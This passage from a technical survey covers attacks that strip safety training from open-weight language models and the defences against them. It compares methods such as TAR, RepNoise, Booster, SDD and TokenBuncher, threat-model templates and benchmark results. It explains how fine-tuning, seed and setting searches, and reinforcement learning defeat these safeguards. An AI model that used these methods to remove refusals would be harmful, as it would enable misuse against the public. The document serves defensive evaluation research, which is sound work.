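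Steps are the easiest unit to count, and developers of defences often use them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claim that their method, TAR, keeps attackers from removing safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". But the amount of work in each step varies. A step that uses 64 examples processes sixteen times as much data as a step that uses four. The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the learning rate.

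Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how many training steps models needed to reach 60% accuracy on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. A model defended with TAR needed about 126 steps at one learning rate and 66 at twice that rate. Because training settings can affect results this much, *TamperBench*, a testing framework, searches over them systematically.

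Getting around a defence can also make each training step slower. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, that rescales parts of the weights to make ordinary training unstable without changing the model's answers. They then proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by enlarging the model. The result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. In tests on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef required roughly four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the strength of the defence. In one case, the average time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

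If the attacker in the invented example could do the same, the attack would again take 100 steps. If cost were proportional to time, each step would now cost about 2.8 cents, and the whole attack about $2.80. A researcher who counted only the steps of ordinary training would still report that the defence had multiplied the cost by 100.

Counting computing power, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, solves this problem because the count rises with the size of the model and of each batch. It leaves out the cost of data. Henderson and colleagues treat data and computing power as two separate costs, and they measure both against an attacker who starts from random weights:

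- Data advantage = best harmful-task performance from the released model − best performance from random weights, with the same n examples.
- Computing advantage = cost of reaching performance p from random weights − cost of reaching p from the released model.

An ideal defence reduces both advantages to zero. "Self-Destructing Models" tests only the first. Its defence tries to stop a model from learning to identify a person's gender from a biography while preserving its ability to identify their profession. An attacker who could try 50 training configurations still identified gender about as poorly as when starting from random weights. This is encouraging, but the task was simple classification and the model was very small.

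No defence of this kind can make an attack cost more than training a model from scratch, because the attacker can always discard the released weights. That cost is very high for a large language model, and Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford it. The practical limit may be much lower, since the attacker can switch to an undefended model of similar ability.

The number of examples matters most when harmful data is scarce. Removing refusals takes little such data. Rosati and colleagues cite an attack that used 100 question-and-answer pairs. Good data for teaching a model about some crimes, such as fraud, is harder to find.

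A budget stated in money covers both data and computing power, and it comes closest to what an attacker has to decide. But what that budget can buy changes with prices. If the price of a step in the invented example fell to 0.4 cents, 10,000 steps would cost 40 dollars, and the attacker with 50 dollars would succeed against the same defence.

Skill is the hardest of an attacker's resources to measure. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that even a defence that demands a substantial training budget deters only attackers with little skill and few resources. One expert can also undo a defence and publish the retrained weights, so that nobody else needs the skill or the budget. People already share such weights on Hugging Face. For a public release, the relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped person willing to share the result, which may be far larger than a typical misuser's.

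No single unit fully describes a training budget. A useful claim would give the number of steps, the batch size and the size of the model being trained, so that readers can work out the computing power and its price at current rates. It would also state the number of examples separately and put the attacker's skill in the template's row for knowledge.

### One number for a whole training run

Weak resistance gives a yes-or-no answer for one threshold and one budget. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead score a model throughout an attack. They fine-tune it on hazardous or related biology data for 500 steps and test it every 100. At each test they calculate a tamper resistance score:

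TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. Multiplying the two prevents a high value on one from hiding a low value on the other. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1 scores 0.09, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the curve of these scores:

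TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

Over 500 steps, this area could be as large as 500, but the published values run from 0.145 to 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed must therefore also have divided by T, although this step is missing from their formula. The TRI they report is effectively the average score during the attack.

An average hides when the defence failed. In this invented example, each cell shows safety × capability:

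| Model | Steps 0 to 250 | Steps 250 to 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | 0.30 |

Model A answers 40% of the hazardous questions correctly at every step. Model B answers 25% correctly until step 250, which is no better than guessing among four options, and 75% after that. B is safer against an attacker limited to 200 steps, but A is safer against one who can run 300. If φ is 60% accuracy, B crosses it and A never does, yet their TRIs are equal.

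The TRI also does not separate the effect of a defence from the qualities of the underlying model. A model scores well if it has good general knowledge and knows little hazardous biology, whatever the reason. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest score in the study, 0.358, with no special defence against tampering. Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Changing only the batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, so the 0.005 gap between the two Llama models is no evidence that the defence helped. Larger gaps are more informative, since Dahlgren and Muhamed found the ranking largely stable across four kinds of attack.

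The model with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Random guessing would give a safety of about 0.75, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Dahlgren and Muhamed treat this as a failure, because TAR made the model safer by making it less useful. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues would count a collapse during an attack as a success for the defender. In their experiments, an attack fails if it doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

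How to interpret a collapse depends on when it happens. A model that is already broken at release harms ordinary users and fails the stability condition, while one that works until someone trains it on harmful data harms the attacker. SpecDef meets the stability condition because it hardly changed scores on ordinary tests before further training. At high strength, it made the model collapse within about ten steps of harmful training. But SpecDef also obstructs harmless training, so it fails on trainability. A low TRI cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need to report safety and capability separately at every test, starting at step 0, and repeat the measurements while training the model on harmless data.

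## An attacker who keeps training after the weights are released

A defence with weak resistance has to hold only up to a training budget T, which the researcher chooses. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and tested six of them against longer training. They ran an ordinary harmful fine-tuning attack for three passes through the data and measured harmfulness and capability during training.

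| Field | Released weights, continued training |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get useful answers to harmful requests; needs no stealth and no trigger |
| Attacker's access | Full weights |
| Attacker's knowledge | Has public harmful data; makes no use of any knowledge of the defence |
| Attacker's budget (added) | The attacker decides after release; the tests used 9,000 examples and 3,375 training steps |
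| Defender's goal | To stop harmful training from working, or to make it ruin the model |
| Defender's control | Before tuning only, up to the release |
| Defender's access | Full weights |
| Defender's auxiliary resources | Harmful requests with safe and harmful answers, from the same dataset as the attack but with no shared examples; ordinary instructions |
| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | None stated; the tests report capability at release and during the attack |
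| Order of moves (added) | The defender commits once; the attacker then chooses how long to train |
| Threshold for success (added) | None stated; the tests compare each model with its own score at release and with an undefended model after the same attack |

The attacker here is willing to train for a long time but is not adaptive, using the same training recipe against every defence. The defender also has the advantage of knowing what kind of harmful data to expect. A defence that fails under these conditions would probably do worse against an attacker who had studied it.

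### The defender moves first

The defender changes the weights before release and cannot revise them afterwards. The attacker trains the released model, tests it, and decides whether to continue. Because the attacker can save copies along the way, the harmfulness available within a budget of T steps is the highest value reached so far:

max over t ≤ T of f(M′_t)

As before, f measures harmfulness and M′_t is the defended model after t steps of harmful training. The maximum of f(M′_t) over t ≤ T cannot fall as T grows. In a test that stops at a fixed step, the tester chooses the length of training, but a real attacker makes that choice after the weights are released. If a defence holds until step 600, it would pass a 500-step test, and an attacker could break it with only 100 more steps.

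Ideally, the defender would prepare the model against the worst attack of any length. But each attack is itself a training run, and the defender would have to find the worst one again after every change to the weights. Developers of defences therefore replace the real attacker with one that takes less computation to simulate. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal set no limit on the attacker's method or budget in their threat model, but they call the resulting optimisation problem intractable. They instead train the model to stay safe when a second neural network adds harmful adapters of limited rank to it, which is a narrower attack than their threat model allows.

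Zloczower and colleagues find this kind of substitution in all fifteen defences. They argue that each defence protects the model against a finite stand-in for the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public.

### Two strategies and four templates

The fifteen defences follow two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to hold the model's safe behaviour in place while somebody trains against it. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it destroy the model's general ability. (Despite its title, "Self-Destructing Models" belongs with the twelve, because its method blocks the harmful task and leaves general ability alone.)

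The survey also sorts the defences into four templates by what each uses to represent the attacker. KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two of them.

| Stand-in for the attacker | Anchoring | Self-destruction | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of limited size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| The representations present when the defender acts | RepNoise, KT-IPA | | None |
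| A short simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, MLAC, KT-IPA | CTRAP | Booster, CTRAP |
| A trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour | | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

The formulas below use the same notation for all the defences. θ is the model's weights. L_safe(θ) is the loss on harmful requests with safe answers, L_harm(θ) is the loss on harmful requests with harmful answers, and L_gen(θ) is the loss on ordinary text. A low loss means the model readily produces those answers. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises a loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights the opposite way.

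**A change of limited size.** Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The shift appeared even on the examples used for safety training, and it grew with the share of harmful data. Their defence trains the model to answer safely in spite of such a shift:

min over θ, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L_safe(θ, ε)

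Here ε is a shift added to the hidden vectors in every layer, ‖ε‖ is its overall size, and ρ is the largest size the defender considers. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds, to a first approximation, the shift of size ρ that raises the loss most, and the second applies that shift while adjusting the weights to lower the loss. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes T-Vaccine, a version that saves memory by shifting only selected layers.

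The defense assumes that an attacker will move the hidden vectors by no more than ρ, but somebody who holds the weights can keep changing them until the shift is larger. The defender can choose a larger ρ, but this makes the model less accurate on the customer's task. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, the share of harmful answers after an attack fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, and task accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0%.

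VAA, the defence that did best in one of the later tests, applies the same idea to the weights. The defender runs a trial fine-tune on harmful data to see which safety examples the model forgets. The defender then trains the model, giving those examples more influence and preparing the model for small changes to its weights.

**The representations present when the defender acts.** RepNoise, by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, minimises

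L_gen(θ) + a · N(θ) − b · L_harm(θ)

N(θ) measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise, and a and b set the strength of the last two terms. Minimising the expression preserves ordinary ability, scrambles the activations on harmful text and makes harmful answers less likely. The defence stopped working when the researchers left the earliest layers unchanged.

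This formula assumes that the attacker depends on the representations that the defender scrambled. It doesn't cover an attacker whose data uses other representations, or who trains for long enough to build new ones. Rosati and colleagues have some evidence for the assumption. In a defended model that they attacked, a simple classifier reading the activations could not detect harmful requests any better than before the attack. That result covers one attack, and a longer one might give a different result.

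**A short simulated attack.** For each training step, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalise the progress it makes:

L_safe(θ) + λ · [ L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − α · u) ], where u = ∇L_harm(θ) ÷ ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖

The vector u has length 1 and points along the harmful gradient, α is the length of the simulated step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the harmful loss is 3.0 before the simulated step and 2.6 after it, the bracket equals 0.4. For a small step, the bracket is roughly α · ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖, so penalising it flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The defence relies on the attack resembling that one step, but a real attacker takes thousands of steps and soon reaches weights where the defence has not flattened the harmful loss.

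TAR simulates longer attacks. It minimises

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(A(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

A is an attack of several steps drawn from a set that the defender has chosen, A(θ) gives the weights after that attack, and E averages over the set. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities, and the two λs balance them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that, with one choice of L_TR, training raised the attacker's loss for the first few simulated steps but left it low for the later ones. A different choice eventually raised the loss throughout the simulated attack. But the protection still depends on which steps the defender simulates, and the formula has no term for anything after them.

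In CTRAP, the defender simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. Actual harmful fine-tuning is supposed to lead the model towards that useless state.

**A trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour.** SEAM tries to make harmful and ordinary learning pull in opposite directions. Its central term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which the defender makes as low as possible:

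cos = (∇L_harm · ∇L_gen) ÷ (‖∇L_harm‖ · ‖∇L_gen‖)

A gradient step of size η on the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about −η · (∇L_harm · ∇L_gen). When the cosine between the two gradients is negative, the ordinary loss rises, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns harmful ones. This approximation is good only for small steps. The defence also depends on the gradients staying opposed as the attacker moves the weights, but the defender made them opposed only near the released weights.

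Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) aim for a similar link with plain supervised fine-tuning. In *SDD*, they pair harmful requests x with good answers y to unrelated questions and minimise −log p(y | x). For example, a request for help with cyberbullying gets a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They reason that harmful fine-tuning makes these good answers less likely and so damages the model's ability to answer anything. Their theorem shows only that general ability falls under some conditions. The method therefore assumes that the attacker's training will damage the model's general ability to write good answers, but that training might only replace the unrelated answers to harmful requests.

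### Seventy-two attacks on defended models

Zloczower and colleagues applied Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD to four open-weight models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. They attacked each of the resulting 24 models at three peak learning rates, 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, which gives 72 runs. They also attacked the four original models in the same way.

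Each attack trained an adapter for three passes over 9,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of eight, so one pass took 1,125 steps. The researchers saved 21 copies of the model during each run. A judge model rated each copy's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness, so an answer that complies but is incoherent should score low. Capability was the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, with 600 questions in total.

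In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so repeating the data was usually not the cause of the defence's failure.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes any rise, even one of 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model ended at 0.528. In this setting, the defenses made almost no difference to an attacker willing to finish the run.

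Other results depend on whether the attacked model was still useful. These are four runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

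The model's capability improved during the attack on Vaccine. Perhaps the defence had suppressed some ordinary ability and further training restored it, but the experiment does not test this. CTRAP lowered Zephyr's capability, but only slightly compared with the collapse it is designed to cause. VAA came closer to destroying Qwen3, whose capability fell to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on questions with four options. The attacker could still have kept the copy from the point when harmfulness peaked, if that copy was capable enough to be useful.

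The test of self-destruction was also fairly easy, because the attack used only harmful examples, with no ordinary data that might have helped the model keep its general ability.

### The defence that held

VAA on Zephyr is an exception to the general pattern. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 over 3,375 steps at all three learning rates, while CTRAP on the same model reached 0.521 in the same number of steps. Capability fell only from 0.425 to 0.378 at the highest learning rate, so a sudden collapse during the attack does not explain the low harmfulness.

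Before release, VAA had already lowered Zephyr's score on the capability tests from 0.664 to 0.425, a loss of more than a third, which fails the stability condition. It is unclear how much of the resistance came from VAA's intended mechanism and how much from general damage to the model. Attacking an undefended model of equally low capability would help to separate the two. VAA did not protect Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, so the method alone does not explain Zephyr's resistance.

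An attacker could also train for more than three passes. Zloczower and colleagues point out that even their longest attack has a finite budget, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer one. The learning rate was also scheduled to decrease towards the end of each run, so a curve that levels off near step 3,375 may reflect the small size of the last updates. A new run starting from the final weights could raise the curve again.

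The same schedule makes the early part of the curves hard to interpret. Because it was set for a long run, the learning rate climbed from zero over the first 337 steps. An attacker who planned to stop at step 300 would have raised it faster. The experiment can therefore show that resistance had faded by a certain point, but not the least training needed to defeat each defence.

### How far the results generalise

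Each run used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks, not repetitions of one. The lack of repetition hardly affects the main finding, since chance would not raise harmfulness by an average of 0.372 across four models. But a difference as small as that between 0.515 and 0.527 on Llama 3.1 is no reason to prefer one defence over another. The 72 runs are also not 72 independent tests, because they come from 24 defended models and every attack used the same 9,000 examples in the same order. Tests that vary the seed, the data and the method of attack are needed to tell whether a defence that survives here does so by luck.

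The defences might also have performed better under other conditions. The researchers applied all six to chat models, whereas Chen and colleagues treat Booster as a method for models that have had only pre-training. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and the researchers adapted it to make models refuse harmful requests. They did search for good settings for four of the defences, but they used the same capability questions to choose the settings and to report the results, which may make those models look slightly more capable than they are.

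Most of the original claims were narrower than the one this experiment tests. The table shows large attacks from four of the papers. The measures differ between rows, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row.

| Defence | Setting | Attack data | Harmfulness with the defence | Harmfulness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Hosted service | 2,500 examples, 5% harmful | 55.4% of answers | 61.4% |
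| Booster | Hosted service | 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 50.9% of answers | 75.3% |
| SDD | Released weights | 100 harmful examples | 0% of answers given the worst rating | 80.0% |
| RepNoise | Released weights | 10,000 harmful examples | Average score of 0.12 | 0.73 |

Vaccine and Booster come from work on hosted services, where the provider decides how long to train. The new results involve an attacker who extends the training, so they do not refute the claims made for hosted services, but they show that a developer should not apply those claims to released weights. Even in the original Booster experiments, harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 50.9% as the customer's dataset grew from 500 to 2,500 examples. Huang and colleagues also say that defences applied during safety training commonly allow more harmful answers as the share of harmful data increases.

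The attack on Booster with 2,500 examples had more steps than the later attack by Zloczower and colleagues. Twenty passes through the data in batches of ten make 5,000 steps, against 3,375. But only a tenth of the data was harmful, so the model was trained on a harmful example 5,000 times, against 27,000 times in the later attack. Continued training is a stronger attack here because all of its data is harmful, which the number of steps doesn't show.

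SDD is a more direct case, because its developers meant it for released weights. They write that no restriction on the attacker's data or training can be effective, yet their main test stops at 100 harmful examples. Harmful fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat on a broad knowledge test from 47.0% to 29.3%, as the developers intended. A further test with much more data also favoured the defence. However, the link between harmful training and general failure did not protect Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the model with SDD gave harmful answers nearly as useful as those of the undefended model.

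RepNoise has the strongest result in the table but was not among the six. Its developers acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it. None of the 72 attacks tested a defence based on scrambling representations, so we don't know from them whether RepNoise's score of 0.12 would last through a longer run.

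## An attacker who tries many settings and methods

Someone who holds a model's weights can attack the model, check the result, and start again from the original copy. A failed attempt wastes only time and computing power, and the attacker can keep only the best result. The template below describes this attacker, with figures from *TamperBench*, a testing framework that searches over attack settings.

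| Field | Released weights, many attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | To get useful answers to harmful requests; needs no stealth and no trigger |
| Attacker's access | Full weights and the model's internal activations |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the published attacks, and learns from the result of each attempt |
| Attacker's budget (added) | Many attempts, keeping the best; the tests allowed 40 for each fine-tuning attack, with 1,350 examples and up to 1,024 steps in each |
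| Defender's goal | To keep the model refusing harmful requests even after the best attempt |
| Defender's control | Before tuning only, up to the release |
| Defender's access | Full weights |
| Defender's auxiliary resources | Harmful and ordinary examples, which vary with the defence |
| Limit on cost to ordinary users (added) | None stated; the tests report each defended model's capability before the attack |
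| Order of moves (added) | The defender commits once; the attacker sees the result of each attempt before the next |
| Threshold for success (added) | No fixed level of harmfulness; the attacked model must keep at least 90% of its capability at release |

### Small changes that overturned two results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the defended models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released. In the original tests, RepNoise had kept a model refusing over 90% of harmful questions after an attack with 10,000 examples, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks its developers considered. Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within each defence's threat model but changed details of the tests.

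Qi and colleagues began with the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. The original RepNoise test used a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five results was almost as bad as the undefended model's. The published score lay within the range of the five runs, so it was correct for one run that happened to favour the defender.

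TAR failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that two of their attacks did not raise accuracy on WMDP-bio, the test of hazardous biological knowledge, and that a third raised it to about 45%. With five seeds per attack, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

The training software also mattered. When Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise developers' training code with a widely used library, the attack became more reliable and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The original code had also trained the model to predict the questions and the blank padding after the answers, which may have weakened the attack. In the original test, 75.3% of the questions also appeared in the examples used to build the defence and to attack it, so the test was poor evidence that RepNoise generalises to harmful requests its developers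 had not used.

A different learning-rate schedule made one unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues traced the unreliability to the first few training steps, when TAR made the updates so large that they seemed to damage the model badly. TAR's protection may have depended on this instability, which a more careful attacker can avoid.

Changing the prompt template exposed a weakness in an early TAR model without any attack. The model had scored about 25% on WMDP-bio, no better than guessing. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but refused harmless biology questions too often.

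Changing the training data also weakened both defences. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 examples with no harmful questions restored much of its ability to answer such questions. The TAR model recovered most of its hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on data chosen to represent what it was supposed to remember. Neither dataset should have brought back harmful information that had been erased, so RepNoise and TAR probably only made it harder to reach.

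Averaging results across attacks can hide the ones that succeed. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the average in their main results, but 20 of the 28 were variations of one attack on the same dataset. Only two trained an adapter, and both largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which makes the defence look successful, but an attacker who can choose will use one of the two attacks that work.

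Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, since the defender cannot choose the attacker's seed. They don't insist that a defence withstand every possible attack. They compare defences to safes with a TL-15 burglary rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could make a similarly limited claim about a defence, provided that they test the whole range of attacks the claim covers.

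### Searching for the worst case

*TamperBench* applies this idea to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and five are defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The framework covers nine threats:

- Harmless fine-tuning, of all the weights or of an adapter, which represents accidental damage.
- Openly harmful fine-tuning, of all the weights, of an adapter, or with the examples translated into French.
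- Three forms of jailbreak-tuning, another class of harmful fine-tuning.
- An attack on the model's internal representations that leaves the weights unchanged.

The researchers ran 40 trials of each of the eight fine-tuning threats on each model, for 320 trials per model and 6,720 in total. A search program chose settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt format based on the results of earlier trials. The researchers did not search over settings for the attack on internal representations, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. Its relatively mild results may therefore understate the danger.

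A judge model then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They discarded any trial that cut capability by more than 10% relative to the model before the attack, and reported the highest harmfulness score among the rest. For example, if one trial reaches a harmfulness of 0.90 but loses 30% of capability, and another reaches 0.84 and loses 7%, the reported score is 0.84.

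Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Even with the limit, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe class of attack, and one form of it gave the highest score on 14 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 when it trained an adapter, so a defender gains little by blocking only the worst attack. Smaller models tended to score lower, mainly because their harmful answers were less specific and convincing, not because they refused more often.

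Of the five defended versions, the one using CRL had almost the same worst case as the undefended model (0.87 against 0.88). TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it also reduced the MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 45% to 18%. Part of that drop occurred because the TAR model did not give answers in the requested format, though it still scored only 24% under a more lenient grader. The 10% limit is relative to this low starting score, so the researchers discarded any attack that made the TAR model lose more than about ten correct answers out of 560. For the undefended model, they allowed a loss of about 25.

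The researchers also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL severely damaged the Llama models without preventing harmful answers. Some of these failures may reflect how the researchers implemented the defences, or that they tested them for purposes the defences weren't designed for. T-Vaccine's developers, for instance, had measured ordinary ability after a customer's fine-tuning, not before it.

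Defenders can also search over settings. The researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3 8B, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full adapter attack, neither defence, tuned or untuned, brought harmfulness below 0.82. These results fit Booster's original purpose of protecting hosted services, where the provider can limit the training.

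### The number of attempts

The 40 trials are part of the attacker's budget, just as the training steps are. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, all 20 attempts fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 88% of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success when p = 10% |
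|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 99% |

To keep the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts below 10%, a defender would have to reduce p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to about 0.5%. A model on which each attempt succeeds 10% of the time is therefore fairly safe against an attacker who has one attempt but unsafe against an attacker who has twenty.

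The same arithmetic applies to testing a defence. A researcher who runs this attack with five seeds will see only failures 59% of the time, and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Five seeds were enough for Qi and colleagues to break RepNoise and TAR, but five failures would have been weak evidence that either defence was sound.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack fails for a reason unrelated to the random seed, twenty attempts with different seeds are no better than one. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when success means the model answers instead of refusing, but harder when checking the answer requires expert knowledge.

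### Switching to reinforcement learning

An attacker can also change the training method. Most of the defences described so far assume supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, study an attacker who uses reinforcement learning instead. They state what both parties can do:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full weights of an open model, or the upload interface of a hosted one | Full weights; can change a hosted model at any time, but an open one only before release |
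| Knowledge | Understands the safety mechanisms and several reinforcement-learning algorithms | Knows that such attacks are possible and how they work |
| Data | Harmful requests and a model that scores how harmful an answer is | Harmful requests similar to the attacker's but not identical; ordinary requests |
| Computing power | Enough to fine-tune the model, but not to train a base model into a capable assistant | Enough to build the defence into the model |
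| Must preserve | General ability and reasoning | Ability on harmless tasks, and the option to fine-tune for them |

The attacker no longer needs to collect harmful answers, because the model generates them. This removes an obstacle that some defenders might rely on.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on the same hardware with similar running times. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The last column gives accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions that the researchers rewrote as openly malicious requests.

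| Attack | Harmful answers | School mathematics | Malicious expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, middle learning rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Supervised training either left many refusals in place or damaged the model's mathematical ability, while reinforcement learning did neither. But Feng and colleagues tried only three learning rates for the supervised attack. *TamperBench* searched much more widely and found supervised attacks that made other models highly harmful while reducing capability by no more than 10%. The advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore be smaller than this table suggests, though it would still need less data.

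Their defence, also called TokenBuncher, targets the variety in a model's answers that reinforcement learning depends on. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If four answers score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.3 and training pushes the model towards the last one. If all four score 0.1, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the scores.

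The measure of variety is entropy. For the next token, it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the training signal, ‖∇J‖, is at most C · √H̄, where J is the attacker's expected reward, H̄ is the average entropy of the model's answers and C is a constant. Because of the square root, entropy has to become very small. Going from two equally likely tokens to a split of 99% and 1% cuts entropy by a factor of about 12, but the upper limit on the signal falls only to 28% of its earlier value.

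Training the model to have low entropy on a set of harmful requests gave limited protection. After the attack, the 7B model still answered 42.5% of harmful requests, because its answers to requests outside the defender's set kept some variety. TokenBuncher therefore also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding low entropy on harmful requests so that the model explores many possible answers and learns to settle on a safe one. On ordinary requests, the defender rewards the model for staying close to its original behaviour.

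A second component, the Token Noiser, adds small random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens when the request is harmful. The noise has little effect in normal use. But an attacker who trains the model away from its safe answer has to make some unlikely tokens more likely, which amplifies the noise and should turn the output into gibberish. Like the self-destructing defences, the Token Noiser is meant to make a successful attack useless.

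Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher reduced the harmful score by an average of 52.4% across three models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP. Attacked models also did worse on the malicious expert questions than unattacked models. Performance fell by only 0.3% on ordinary tasks and 0.3% on creative tasks, where variety is most useful.

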